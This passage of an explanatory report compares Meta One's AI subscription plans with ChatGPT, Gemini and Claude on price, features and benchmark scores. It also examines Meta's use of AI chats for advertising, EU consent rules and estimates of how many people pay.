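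The European Commission has yet to decide whether the ban and the fee broke the law. Meta appealed against the order to the EU's General Court in August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. If Meta wins before the Commission decides, it could start charging rival chatbots in Europe again.

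## How do the prices compare with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude?

Meta's two consumer plans cost almost the same as plans that OpenAI and Google were already selling. OpenAI charges $8 and $20 a month for its two cheapest ChatGPT plans, and Google charges $7.99 and $19.99 for more use of its chatbot, Gemini. The plans differ much more in what they include than in price, and at $20 the comparison mostly favours Meta's rivals.

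### US prices in May and now

The table gives monthly US prices for individuals. The ChatGPT prices come mainly from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) and *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. Lindy, a company that sells AI assistants, still listed Go at $8 in the autumn. The Decoder reported the Google prices in May, when Google reorganised its plans.

| Plan | 27 May 2026 | Latest price, and its date |
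| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta One Plus, later Meta One Core | $7.99 (not yet on sale in the US) | $7.99 (September) |
| Meta One Premium | $19.99 (not yet on sale in the US) | $19.99 (September) |
| ChatGPT Go | $8 | $8 (autumn) |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | $20 (December) |
| ChatGPT Pro | $100 or $200 | $100, $200 or $500 (autumn) |
| Google AI Plus | $7.99 | $7.99 (May) |
| Google AI Pro | $19.99 | $19.99 (May) |
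| Google AI Ultra | $99.99 or $200 | $99.99 or $200 (May) |

The recent price changes have all been to plans costing about $100 or more. In May, Google added the $99.99 version of Ultra and cut the most expensive one from $250 to $200. OpenAI added a $100 plan in the spring and a $500 plan on 29 September. Prices at about $8 and $20 did not change, at least at OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI competed by changing what those plans include. The Google prices given here are six months old, so a buyer should check them.

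Anthropic launched Claude Pro at $20 a month in 2023 and added two Max plans, at $100 and $200, in 2025. It had no plan near $8 at that time. Microsoft introduced a $19.99 plan in October 2025 that combines its Copilot assistant with Word, Excel and its other office software. Elon Musk's xAI charged $30 a month in 2025 for SuperGrok, the main paid version of its chatbot Grok. These prices are at least a year old and may have changed, but they suggest that $20 was a standard price for a capable assistant well before Meta adopted it.

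### Did Meta have the first plan near $8?

OpenAI and Google were already selling plans in the United States at about the same price when Meta announced its $7.99 tier. OpenAI had sold ChatGPT Go there for $8 since 16 January 2026, more than four months before Meta's announcement. Google AI Plus launched there at $7.99 on 27 January, according to MacRumors' *Google Brings Cheaper $7.99 'AI Plus' Plan to 35 Countries, Including U.S* (2026). The Next Web was therefore wrong to call Meta's tier "an entry point that neither OpenAI nor Google currently offers".

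Both plans launched abroad before they reached the United States. OpenAI launched Go in India in August 2025 and extended it to 170 more countries before the American launch. Google began selling AI Plus abroad in late summer 2025, according to Android Authority.

The claim is probably false in Meta's test markets too. In January, OpenAI said it was rolling out Go everywhere ChatGPT was available, with local prices in some countries. Google made AI Plus available wherever it sold its other AI plans, which it now sells in more than 150 countries and territories. In May, Meta was the only one of the three companies without an $8 AI plan in the United States, because it had not yet started selling Meta One Plus there.

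Meta's $7.99 plan was one cent cheaper than OpenAI's nearest equivalent and the same price as Google's. The Next Web was right that $7.99 was less than half the price of ChatGPT Plus and Google AI Pro, but those are the wrong plans to compare it with.

### What about $8 buys

The ChatGPT column below combines OpenAI's January description of Go, its *ChatGPT release notes*, and its *Pricing* page, which listed each plan's contents in June. The Google column combines Google's January launch announcement with The Decoder's May report.

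| | Meta One Core | ChatGPT Go | Google AI Plus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text model | No upgrade listed | GPT-6 Luna, as in the free version | Gemini 3 Pro at the January launch |
| Images | More | Ten times the free limit in January | Twice the free limits |
| Video | More | None listed | Making and editing video |
| Agent for longer tasks | Not included | No Dots | No Gemini Spark as of May |
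| Cloud storage | None listed | None listed | 200 GB |
| Adverts | No removal listed | May appear | No removal listed |
| Main extra | Three app subscriptions | Longer memory of past chats | Sharing with five relatives |

ChatGPT Go has become harder to justify since January. At launch, it offered ten times as many messages, file uploads and images as the free version. In August, OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats and a button for harder questions, according to the trade site Arabian Reseller. Since October, free users and Go subscribers have had the same model. Someone who mostly types questions gains little from either Go or the AI allowance in Core.

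Google's plan includes more features that a buyer can check, such as 200 gigabytes of storage, research and writing help in NotebookLM, and filmmaking tools. A subscriber can share the plan with up to five family members, which works out to $1.33 a month each for six people. Meta's Core plan covers one person's linked accounts.

In January, Google also gave AI Plus benefits at no extra charge to customers who paid $9.99 a month for two terabytes of storage. Meta is trying something similar with Instagram and WhatsApp features, but Google had the advantage of customers who were already paying.

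Going by the published plans, Google AI Plus is the best of the three for someone who only wants AI. Core is better for someone who would buy Instagram Plus and WhatsApp Plus anyway, because it adds extra AI use for $1.01 more. Neither OpenAI nor Google sells extra AI use for a dollar.

### What about $20 buys

At this price, ChatGPT and Gemini subscribers get a better text model than free users, but Meta does not list one among the benefits of Premium.

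| | Meta One Premium | ChatGPT Plus | Google AI Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text model | No upgrade listed | GPT-6 Sol | Google's Pro model |
| Reasoning | No extra use listed | A control for how much the model reasons | Four times the free limits |
| Images | "Expanded" allowance | More complex and accurate images | Four times the free limits |
| Video | "Expanded" allowance | None listed | Making and editing video |
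| Coding | None listed | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | None listed |
| Agent for longer tasks | Sold separately | Dots, since 2 December | No Gemini Spark as of May |
| Cloud storage | None listed | None listed | 5 TB |
| Adverts | No removal listed | None in ChatGPT | None removed from Gemini, but includes YouTube Premium Lite |

OpenAI aims Plus at people who use ChatGPT for work. Besides Codex, subscribers get ChatGPT Work, which produces documents, spreadsheets and presentations and can use other apps. They can also build and publish websites, and upload meeting recordings to get transcripts. OpenAI lets some of them use their allowance in other companies' apps. Meta sells its own coding product, Muse Code, separately from Meta One.

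Google's AI Pro includes five terabytes of storage, 25 times as much as AI Plus, and YouTube Premium Lite, a cheaper version of YouTube's subscription. The extra AI use alone is poor value, because AI Pro costs $19.99 for four times the free limits, or about $5 for each multiple, while AI Plus costs $7.99 for twice the free limits, or about $4. Upgrading from AI Plus therefore makes more sense for the model, the storage or YouTube than for more requests alone.

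Meta's upgrade looks worse by the same reasoning. Moving from Core to Premium costs an extra $12 a month and adds only a larger allowance, while the same increase at OpenAI buys a better model, no adverts, more coding and an agent.

Premium does have an advantage over ChatGPT Plus in video generation, which is one of the main features Meta sells and is not among the benefits OpenAI lists for Plus. Someone who makes short Instagram videos every day may not need a coding agent, so Meta's relevant competitor for them is Google.

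### OpenAI's Dots

On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its Dots agents to ChatGPT Plus subscribers. Before that, most individual users needed a Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month, but *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested Dots with some Plus subscribers in November.

A Dot keeps working between conversations, on its own computer in the cloud. The user gives it a goal, connects it to apps such as email and decides what it may do alone. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. The Dot checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. Subscribers in the United States can also approve purchases through a payment feature in ChatGPT.

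The cost of computing had delayed this wider release. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in early November the head of ChatGPT's consumer business called Dots "compute-heavy" and said OpenAI needed a breakthrough in efficiency first. At launch, Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's best model. OpenAI has since begun sending many of Dots' tasks to cheaper models. The newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder tasks in OpenAI's own test of everyday chores, such as ordering groceries and booking classes.

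The lowest price for a Dot fell by 80%, and the cost of a hard task fell by about 86% on that measure, so OpenAI may be able to offer Dots at $20 without losing more on each task than it did at $100. The price could still be too low to last. Forlini also reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, more than it had planned, and is struggling to raise money. OpenAI could respond by tightening the limits on Plus without changing the plan's price.

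Dots weaken the case for Meta One Premium, which costs a cent less than ChatGPT Plus and includes no agent. They weaken the case for the Muse agent less, because Meta gives most people a large weekly allowance of it for free. An American who only wants an agent can try Meta's first and subscribe to ChatGPT Plus if Meta's isn't good enough.

OpenAI made Dots available in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland on 2 December, five days before the Muse agent arrived in the European Union. Anthropic released a similar agent, Claude Duet, as a research preview on 21 October. According to *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026), Claude Duet was not yet available to European consumers when OpenAI expanded.

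Google was less competitive on price in May. It planned to test its agent, Gemini Spark, first with Ultra subscribers in the United States, who pay at least $99.99 a month.

### Limits that nobody can compare

Meta describes its allowances as "more" and "expanded", without giving numbers. OpenAI and Google publish multiples of their free limits, but those limits can change, and a larger multiple doesn't always mean a larger allowance. In a hypothetical example, a company that gives free users 3 images a day and subscribers ten times as many offers subscribers 30, while one that gives free users 20 and subscribers twice as many offers them 40.

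OpenAI's Pro plans show that advertised usage multiples can be misleading. In the spring, OpenAI advertised "5x or 20x" the usage of Plus, for $100 or $200. An employee, Thibault Sottiaux, then explained that the plans offered at least ten and twenty times as much, but only because of a doubling that would end on 31 May. The Decoder calculated that the normal multiples could be five and ten, which Sottiaux did not confirm. If so, OpenAI had advertised the $100 plan's normal allowance alongside the $200 plan's doubled one, which made the $200 plan appear to offer four times the usage of the $100 plan instead of twice.

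Allowances can also change while the price stays the same. On 29 September, OpenAI reopened its $200 plan to new customers with half the allowance existing subscribers had for coding and office work, and warned existing subscribers that theirs would shrink a month later. On 29 October, it cancelled that cut and raised the newer customers' allowance to match.

The $20 plans have similar problems. OpenAI says the limits on Plus "may vary based on system conditions", so a subscriber may get less when many people are using ChatGPT. According to a pricing guide by Digital Applied (2026), Google switched in May to limits based on how much computing a person uses over five hours, but did not publish the thresholds. A subscriber who makes long requests may now reach the limit sooner for the same $19.99.

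Buyers therefore can't work out which plan gives the most images or videos per dollar. They can compare what the companies specify, such as storage, model name and whether an agent is included. For everything else, the practical test is to do a normal week's work with each service and see which ones reach their usage limits.

### How good are Meta's models?

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each make up a quarter of the score. Version 5 of the index came out on 27 October with new, harder tests, so its scores can't be compared with those from earlier versions.

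The scores below use version 5. Most come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2's score comes from Voss' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's score is its predecessor's 57 plus its reported gain of 5 points.

| Model | Company | Score in November 2026 |
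| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 |

Muse Wonder scores 21 points below the leader and is expensive for its score. It costs $6.95 per test task at developer prices, while GPT-6.2 Sol scores 13 points more for about 94 cents. Anthropic's best models cost more than Muse Wonder, at about $10 a task for Claude Opus 5.5.

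Meta looked much stronger before Artificial Analysis changed its tests. On 2 September, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) reported that only two Claude models ranked above Meta's. On 13 October, Muse Wonder Full, a stronger version of Muse Wonder, scored 56, tying with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and beating GPT-6 Astra by 3 points (Chen, 2026, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*).

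Two weeks later, on version 5 of the index, Anthropic and OpenAI models held the top five places and a Google model came next with 50. Muse Wonder Full therefore scored at most 50, while GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Meta's model still led one of the nine tests, which covered working with documents.

The ranking may have changed because the new coding and science tests suit Meta's models less. Or the models may do worse on questions that their developers have not seen, since 60% of version 5 relies on private questions or answers. Meta disputes this second explanation in its launch post for Muse Wonder, which reports that Muse Wonder Full did better on tasks Meta had not targeted in training than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 would predict. But that compares one Meta model with another, so it does not show how either would compare with Claude or GPT on unfamiliar tasks.

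### Do the rankings apply to a subscription?

Meta One subscribers may not get Muse Wonder, since neither consumer plan lists it and Meta offered Muse Wonder Full only with Muse Code. Muse Wonder costs $6.95 per task on the index, so the whole Premium fee would cover fewer than three tasks. Those tasks are much harder than an ordinary question, but the cost still gives Meta a strong reason to run its chatbot on a cheaper model.

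Muse Ember costs 14 cents a task, about a fiftieth as much as Muse Wonder, and no model that scores at least as high costs less. It has less factual knowledge than comparable models, but it often declines to answer when unsure. On a test of how often models guess when they lack the answer, its rate was 17%, against 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. For someone asking about a medicine or a train time, that could matter more than a high score in physics. Meta has released Muse Ember to developers and in Muse Code, so it may not be the model that answers in WhatsApp either.

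ChatGPT Plus subscribers do not get every model at the top of the table. In October, OpenAI gave them GPT-6 Sol for ordinary chats and kept GPT-6 Astra for the Pro reasoning option. They could also use GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55 on the index, for coding and office work.

Scores also depend on how long a model is allowed to think. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in October at its highest setting but 35 at its lowest, 9 points below Muse Wonder at its best. A chatbot that answers within seconds is probably using a lower setting than the one used for its maker's headline score. In daily use, the gap between the assistants could be larger than the table suggests, or much smaller.

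Many people would judge a chatbot by whether they like its answers. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) compared the index with Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. OpenAI's models did better in the index's tests than in Arena's votes. Gemini 4 Carbon led both in the first week of November.

Another independent benchmark also puts one of Meta's rivals first, but its tasks are even further from consumers' needs. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. It adds that many tasks already don't justify the cost of Claude Fable 5.2. Those surely include consumer tasks such as planning a birthday party.

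The largest gap in this evidence is that the Intelligence Index does not rate images and videos, which are mainly what Premium sells. Someone who likes Meta's pictures more than Google's has a good reason to prefer Premium, regardless of Muse Wonder's coding score.

### Reach or quality?

Meta's best argument for its prices is convenience. People can edit a picture in Instagram before posting it, instead of making it in ChatGPT, saving it and uploading it. The subscription also includes features that only Meta can sell. But The Next Web pointed out that people think of Meta's apps as free, and The Decoder called the paid app features "mostly cosmetic".

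This argument works well at $7.99 but poorly at $19.99. Someone who pays $20 for AI probably uses it often, and so has more reason to care about the quality of answers and less reason to mind opening another app. At that price, OpenAI offers a stronger model for text, a coding agent and Dots, while Google offers a better model and 5 terabytes of storage. Meta offers more pictures and videos but does not say how many.

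Buyers can also combine cheaper plans. Core and Google AI Plus together cost $15.98 a month, $4.01 less than Premium. The two plans include the same app subscriptions as Premium, AI allowances from two companies and 200 gigabytes of storage. Premium is the better choice only for someone who has used up Core's allowance and wants to keep making images and videos inside Meta's apps.

Most people who like Meta's apps but want a stronger assistant can keep using Meta AI for free and pay OpenAI, Google or Anthropic $20. Meta's reach does little to prevent this, because the free chatbot stays in WhatsApp even if they pay a rival. To win those customers at $20, Meta would probably have to add something they now pay its rivals for, and the Muse agent is the obvious candidate.

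## Does paying remove adverts or keep chats out of advertising?

None of the Meta One plans removes adverts from Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, and Meta does not mention exempting subscribers from its policy of using conversations with Meta AI to choose adverts. Meta sells people in the European Union and the United Kingdom a separate subscription that removes adverts from Facebook and Instagram.

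### The "ad-free" mistake

Meta lists in detail the benefits of all six plans for consumers, creators and businesses, and does not include the removal of adverts. Yet the day after the May announcement, Miller (2026), in *Meta Introduces Meta One Subscription Service for Ad-Free Experience*, told investors that customers could use Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp without adverts from $7.99 a month. Meta is very unlikely to have left this out by mistake, because it advertises even custom app icons, and many people would value the removal of adverts more than the rest of the plan.

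Meta's general terms include a clause in which users "agree that we can show you personalized ads", according to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms. The benefits Meta lists for Meta One subscribers include no exception to this clause, though its help pages on Meta One don't explicitly say that adverts stay.

People could easily mistake Meta One for a worldwide version of the ad-free subscription Meta had sold in Europe since 2023. But an ad-free Core plan at $7.99 would lose Meta money in the United States, where an average user brings in at least about $17 a month, mostly from adverts. Meta would have to charge about $25 a month for an ad-free Core plan to collect as much as it does from a Core subscriber who sees adverts.

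### From a chat about hiking to an advert for boots

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used what people type or say to Meta AI to choose the adverts and posts they see. Meta (2025) announced the change on 1 October and began notifying users on 7 October. The policy also covers Meta's other generative AI features. Fortune (2025) reports that the policy includes what people say to the AI through Meta's Ray-Ban glasses.

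Meta's example is a chat about hiking. If an American asks Meta AI in Instagram to plan a first weekend in the mountains, Meta can infer an interest in hiking, just as it could if the person had liked a hiking page. Its models can then use that interest when choosing adverts.

A chat can change which advert wins the auction for advertising space. Suppose a mattress company and a boot company each offer Meta $1 per click, and Meta's models estimate a 1% chance that this person will click the mattress advert. Showing it would earn Meta an average of 1 cent. Before the chat, the estimated chance of a click on the boot advert is 0.5%, so the mattress advert wins. After the chat, that estimate rises to 2%, so showing the boot advert would earn an average of 2 cents, and the person sees it instead. These numbers are invented, and the real auction is more complicated.

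The boot company pays Meta to find likely customers, so it doesn't need to see the chat, and Meta says it does not sell personal data to advertisers. The same conversation can also affect which unpaid content Meta shows, such as hiking groups or friends' posts about trails.

### Which chats Meta leaves out

Meta says it does not use conversations about these topics to show people adverts:

- religious views or philosophical beliefs
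- political views or trade union membership
- sexual orientation
- health
- racial or ethnic origin

The list does not include debts, divorce or job searches, which many people would consider private. Meta's promise also mentions only adverts, so it is unclear whether a chat about one of the listed topics can influence which posts and reels a person sees.

Many conversations will mix topics Meta can use for advertising with topics it excludes. For example, a request for hiking boots that support a bad knee involves both hiking and health. Meta might ignore the whole request, or ignore the knee and use the interest in boots to choose adverts. In its announcement, Meta doesn't explain how it would separate the two topics.

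The policy also depends on where people live. Meta said it was making the change in "most regions" but did not name the exceptions. Press coverage at the time generally listed these as the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Meta hoped to extend the policy everywhere "soon", and it is unclear whether all three were still exempt in December 2026.

### How a subscription can give Meta more data

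Meta most likely treats subscribers' chats like everyone else's. It announced the chat policy almost eight months before Meta One, and its descriptions of the plans don't mention different treatment for subscribers' chats. If Meta kept those chats out of advertising, it would have good reason to promote this as a benefit. Meta says its general Privacy Policy covers subscription information, such as renewal dates and payment details.

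A subscription may increase the data Meta can use. Under the chat policy, Meta combines information from accounts in the same Accounts Center. If someone has not added their WhatsApp account, Meta says it will not use their WhatsApp conversations with Meta AI to personalise their other accounts. But subscribers have a reason to add it, since Meta provides their benefits only on linked accounts.

If someone buys Core on Instagram and then links WhatsApp to get the WhatsApp Plus features included in the price, their questions to Meta AI on WhatsApp can start to influence the adverts they see on Instagram. This changes nothing for people who had already linked their accounts, and it applies to conversations with Meta AI, not messages to friends.

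Subscribers also tend to use AI more, so Meta can learn more about them. Someone who uses a Premium allowance to make fifty pictures of new kitchens may soon renovate, and kitchen companies would pay well to reach them.

### The privacy objection and Meta's reply

People often accept advertising because a service is free. That justification is weaker for Premium subscribers, who pay $19.99 a month and may still supply data for adverts.

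The American privacy group EPIC has asked the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, to suspend Meta's use of AI chats for advertising. EPIC notes that Meta announced AI features across its apps in September 2023 but did not disclose this use of the chats until October 2025. EPIC also considers Meta's email notice to users too brief. An existing FTC order bars Meta from misrepresenting how private it keeps people's information. EPIC's complaint covers everyone who talks to Meta AI, whether or not they pay.

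Meta's public defence is also about users in general. Meta treats a chat as one more signal, like a post or a "like", and says many people expect their activity to make what they see more relevant. It points to Ads Preferences, where people can adjust the adverts they see, and told Fortune that users can "reset or correct an AI" in their settings.

The comparison with a "like" is not very convincing. A "like" shows that someone is interested in hiking, but a conversation can also reveal when they are going, what they can afford and what worries them about the trip. Meta's announcement describes no setting that keeps all of a person's chats out of advertising. It presents the choice between voice and text as a form of control, but Meta uses both for advertising.

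Meta could make a better argument about price, because a plan without advertising income would cost Americans much more than $7.99. But that argument would justify showing adverts to subscribers more than it would justify using their chats to choose those adverts. Meta sold adverts profitably before it used AI conversations, so exempting subscribers' chats would probably cost it only a small part of its advertising income.

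For now, subscribers who want to limit this use of their data can leave WhatsApp out of Accounts Center, though they would lose some benefits they have paid for, or they can use another chatbot for private questions.

### The ad-free subscription in Europe

Meta's European "Subscription for no ads" covers Facebook and Instagram. The UK prices below come from Meta's *Facebook and Instagram to Offer Subscription for No Ads in the UK* (2025). The EU prices date from a cut that Chan reported in *Worried about creepy ads on Instagram and Facebook?* (2024). Either set of prices may have changed since.

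| | Meta One Core | Subscription for no ads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly price | $7.99 in the United States | EU: €5.99 on the web, €7.99 in the apps; UK: £2.99 on the web, £3.99 in the apps |
| Meta's adverts on Facebook and Instagram | Stay | Removed |
| Use of the subscriber's data for adverts | No exemption listed | Meta says it stops |
| Extra AI use and app features | Included | None listed |

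The UK price covers only one account. Meta adds £2 a month on the web, or £3 in the apps, for each additional account in the same Accounts Center. Someone with one Facebook account and one Instagram account therefore pays £4.99 a month on the web or £6.99 in the apps, instead of the advertised £2.99 or £3.99.

The Media Leader notes that subscribers still see advertising in creators' sponsored posts, because companies pay the creators for those and Meta does not place them as adverts. Meta also still collects subscribers' data and personalises the posts they see, so Android Authority warned readers not to think of the subscription as privacy protection. Unlike Meta One, though, the subscription comes with a promise that Meta won't use subscribers' data to show them adverts.

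People in the EU and the UK can pay to avoid adverts, but if the reported regional exemptions still apply, Meta does not use their AI chats for advertising whether or not they pay. Meta does use Americans' chats for advertising, and it offers them no ad-free subscription.

### Why regulators prompted it

The European subscription grew out of a dispute about consent. In 2019, Germany's competition authority barred Meta from combining personal data from different sources without users' consent. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, later required such companies to get users' consent before using data from third parties for advertising.

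In November 2023, Meta asked Facebook and Instagram users in the EU to either pay for a version without adverts or agree to full use of their data for personalised adverts. Regulators objected that people cannot consent freely if refusing costs money. Under the Digital Markets Act, Meta must also offer people who refuse an equivalent service that uses less of their data.

Meta added a free option with less personalised adverts in November 2024 and cut the price of the subscription. In April 2025 the European Commission ruled that the original two-way choice had broken the law and fined Meta €200 million, according to The Current, a news site about advertising. The Commission did not decide whether the 2024 version was legal.

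The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, issued guidance that allows companies to offer a choice between consent and payment. Meta set its lower UK price in response. Britons who don't pay still get personalised adverts, and Meta has not had to add the less personalised option it must offer in the EU. Meta praised the British approach and accused EU regulators of demanding more than the law requires.

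### Is the European version legal now?

The legal position in the EU is still unsettled. In December 2025, the European Commission welcomed Meta's promise to give users a clearer choice between full and limited ad personalisation from January 2026 (*Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads*, 2025). But a Commission spokesperson said "The case is not concluded" (The Brussels Times, *Meta moves to accommodate Europe on the issue of personalised ads*).

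*Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (March 2026), an analysis by BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, argues that the January version still breaks EU law. On the first screen, users choose between paying for no adverts and continuing free with adverts. The less personalised option appears only after they choose adverts. Someone who wants less tracking could therefore pay for the subscription without learning that a free alternative exists.

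BEUC also objects that Meta interrupts people who choose less personalised adverts with "ad breaks", which pause their browsing. It argues that having less data does not force Meta to add these breaks. That is a strong point, because Meta could show less relevant adverts in the usual places. Meta probably uses the breaks because less relevant adverts earn less, and making people watch them can recover some of the difference. The Digital Markets Act does not allow the less personalised option to be of lower quality, so the breaks could matter a great deal in a ruling.

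BEUC campaigns for consumers, and its analysis is not a legal decision. BEUC asked the Commission to impose regular penalty payments until Meta complies. Consumer protection authorities were still pursuing a separate case against Meta in early 2026. Germany's highest civil court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a company misleads people by calling a service free while it profits from their data. Meta still describes the version with adverts as "free of charge", and could have to change that wording if the court finds the practice misleading.

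In January, Meta (2026) told investors it had "aligned with the European Commission" on the changes. By July, Meta (2026) no longer mentioned them in its outlook and cited cases about young users as its example of legal risk. Meta may have become less worried about the dispute, but the Commission does not appear to have closed it or ruled on the January version.

### Does Meta AI itself show adverts?

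There is no sign that Meta had put adverts or sponsored answers inside Meta AI by early December 2026. Meta told Fortune in October 2025 that adverts would not appear in chatbot conversations. According to Fortune's summary, it also said its AI work was "currently" focused on building a good product, so it could still add adverts later. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, according to eWeek's *The Ads Are Here* (2026).

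The closest thing to adverts in Meta AI is a shopping feature that suggests products and links to the shops that sell them. Meta began testing it in the United States in early 2026. eWeek's *Meta Tests AI Shopping Feature in Chatbot for US Users* reports that a request for puffer jackets produced women's styles suited to New York, because the chatbot used the person's location and guessed their gender from their name.

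Personalised suggestions like these are adverts only if shops can pay to appear or to rank higher. MediaPost's *Meta Tests Shopping Recommendations In Chatbot Browser* reported that Meta had not said whether it favoured its advertisers or what commission it might take. Someone who asks Meta AI for hiking boots therefore cannot be sure why it suggests a particular pair. Nothing in the Core or Premium benefits would prevent Meta from showing paid suggestions to subscribers too.

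## How many people have paid?

Meta has not said how many people pay for Meta One. The only figure it has given is 15 million "subscriptions and trials" at the worldwide launch on 15 September 2026, according to Reuters. The number of paying customers was almost certainly lower then, and very few of them can have been paying for AI.

### What Meta counted

Someone who took a free month of Instagram Plus and cancelled before paying anything may count towards the 15 million just as much as someone who has paid every month since June. *Meta's subscription push lifts Instagram in-app purchase revenue 475 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes the 15 million as the number reached "to date". If that is a running total, it could also include paid subscriptions that people have since cancelled.

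Meta counted subscriptions and trials, not people, so someone with both Instagram Plus and WhatsApp Plus was probably counted twice. The total may also have included Meta Verified customers, since reports differed on which subscriptions the Meta One name covered.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 5 million of the 15 million subscriptions were trials. If 2 million people each held two of the paid subscriptions and everyone else held one, Meta would have 8 million paying customers, about half the headline number.

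Meta also didn't separate the cheap app subscriptions from the AI plans. A WhatsApp Plus subscription that costs about a dollar a month in a poorer country counts the same as Premium at $19.99. But the AI plans can't have made up much of the total, because Meta had barely begun selling them. The test started in Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia, which have about 36 million people between them. If 1% of them had bought or tried an AI plan, that would be 360,000 people, or 2.4% of the 15 million. Meta may have added countries during the summer, but both plans still had limited availability at the end of it. Nearly all the rest must have been app subscriptions, with a smaller number of plans for creators and businesses.

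Fifteen million is still a lot for products that had been on general sale for less than four months. Snapchat+, launched in June 2022, took more than three years to reach 25 million subscribers. But Meta has a far larger audience, and 15 million is only about 0.4% of the 3.6 billion people who use its apps on an average day.

### No newer count since September

Meta had not given subscriber numbers for each plan by 20 October, according to Rojas. Zuckerberg gave several figures for the Muse agent but none for Meta One in his opening remarks on the next day's earnings call, according to 东方财富网's abridged translation. He said about 25% of the agent's 10 million account holders used it on any given day, which WGAU's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026) also reports. There is no sign that Meta had updated the 15 million figure by early December.

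Companies usually publicise numbers that make a product look good, so Zuckerberg's choice of figures could mean that Meta One was growing slowly. It could also mean that he considered the agent more important, since he spent much of his speech on the agent and called it one of the most successful launches in Meta's history.

Meta's accounts don't show how many people have paid either. Other revenue, which includes subscriptions, grew 59% in the third quarter compared with a year earlier, according to the translation. It had grown by the same percentage in the third quarter of 2025, when Meta sold neither the app subscriptions nor the AI plans. The increase was larger in dollars this time, about $400 million, but WhatsApp's paid messaging was also growing, and Meta doesn't publish separate figures for messaging and subscriptions. The quarter also ended on 30 September, only 15 days after the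 worldwide launch.

### What Appfigures estimated

The best outside evidence comes from Appfigures, a company that estimates how much apps earn. It estimated Instagram's worldwide revenue from purchases at about $1.2 million a day in the week of 9 September, and Facebook's at $528,000, according to the TechCrunch article that Ammon News republished. The earlier Instagram figure below comes from Rojas, and the earlier Facebook figure is derived from the increase Rojas calculates.

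| App | Earlier daily revenue | Daily revenue, week of 9 September | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram | $209,000 | $1,200,000 | 475% |
| Facebook | $217,000 | $528,000 | 143% |
| Both | $426,000 | $1,728,000 | 306% |

Companies like Appfigures can't see Meta's accounts, so they generally estimate revenue from the public rankings of top-earning apps in Apple's and Google's stores. They use sales figures shared by other developers to work out roughly how much an app in a given position earns. This works less well when an app's revenue changes suddenly, or when few apps of similar size share their data.

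The estimates cover purchases that people make through the app stores, so they leave out Meta's ordinary advertising income and anything people buy on the web. Besides Meta One, they include Meta Verified, gifts to creators and, on iPhones, payments people make to promote their own posts, so both apps already had some in-app revenue before Meta introduced the new subscriptions. The published figures don't include WhatsApp, where Meta sells its cheapest plan.

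It is also unclear whether the figures include the commission of up to 30% that Apple and Google keep. If they do, Meta receives less than the amounts in the table.

TechCrunch and Rojas report the same amounts and percentages but disagree about their source and the comparison period. TechCrunch says Appfigures compared the week of 9 September with the week before it. Rojas credits the estimates to a second company, Apptopia, and compares them with the previous eight weeks. Two companies are unlikely to have produced identical estimates independently, so this is probably one set of numbers with a muddled attribution and shouldn't count as two confirmations.

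### From one week to a year

At $1.728 million a day, Instagram and Facebook would take in about $630 million a year from purchases. Only the increase can be credited to the new subscriptions, which Rojas calculates would be worth $475 million a year. Both figures would be right only if purchases continued at the rate of one unusual week.

This assumption is risky because a monthly subscriber pays on the day they sign up and then not again for a month. The increase of $1.3 million a day adds up to about $9.1 million over the week. If that money came from a single wave of new subscribers, the same people would pay another $9.1 million in October, and the total over a year would be about $109 million, less than a quarter of Rojas's figure. It would be lower still if many cancelled. But if just as many new people signed up every week and most of them stayed, revenue would rise further once the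 first group began to renew, and $475 million would be too low.

Neither account explains what happened around 9 September. Meta may have opened the subscriptions to more people that week, or many free trials may have ended and become paid plans. If trials were the reason, many of the new paying subscribers may have forgotten to cancel, and some would leave after noticing the first charge.

TechCrunch attributed the jump to Instagram Plus and the other app subscriptions, which is much more plausible than Rojas's link to the launch of the Meta One bundle. The bundle went on sale worldwide on 15 September, the day TechCrunch published the estimates, so almost all the revenue must have come from earlier sales. The estimates are therefore evidence that people will pay for story features and custom icons, but they are almost no evidence about demand for Meta AI.

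### Do the two figures agree?

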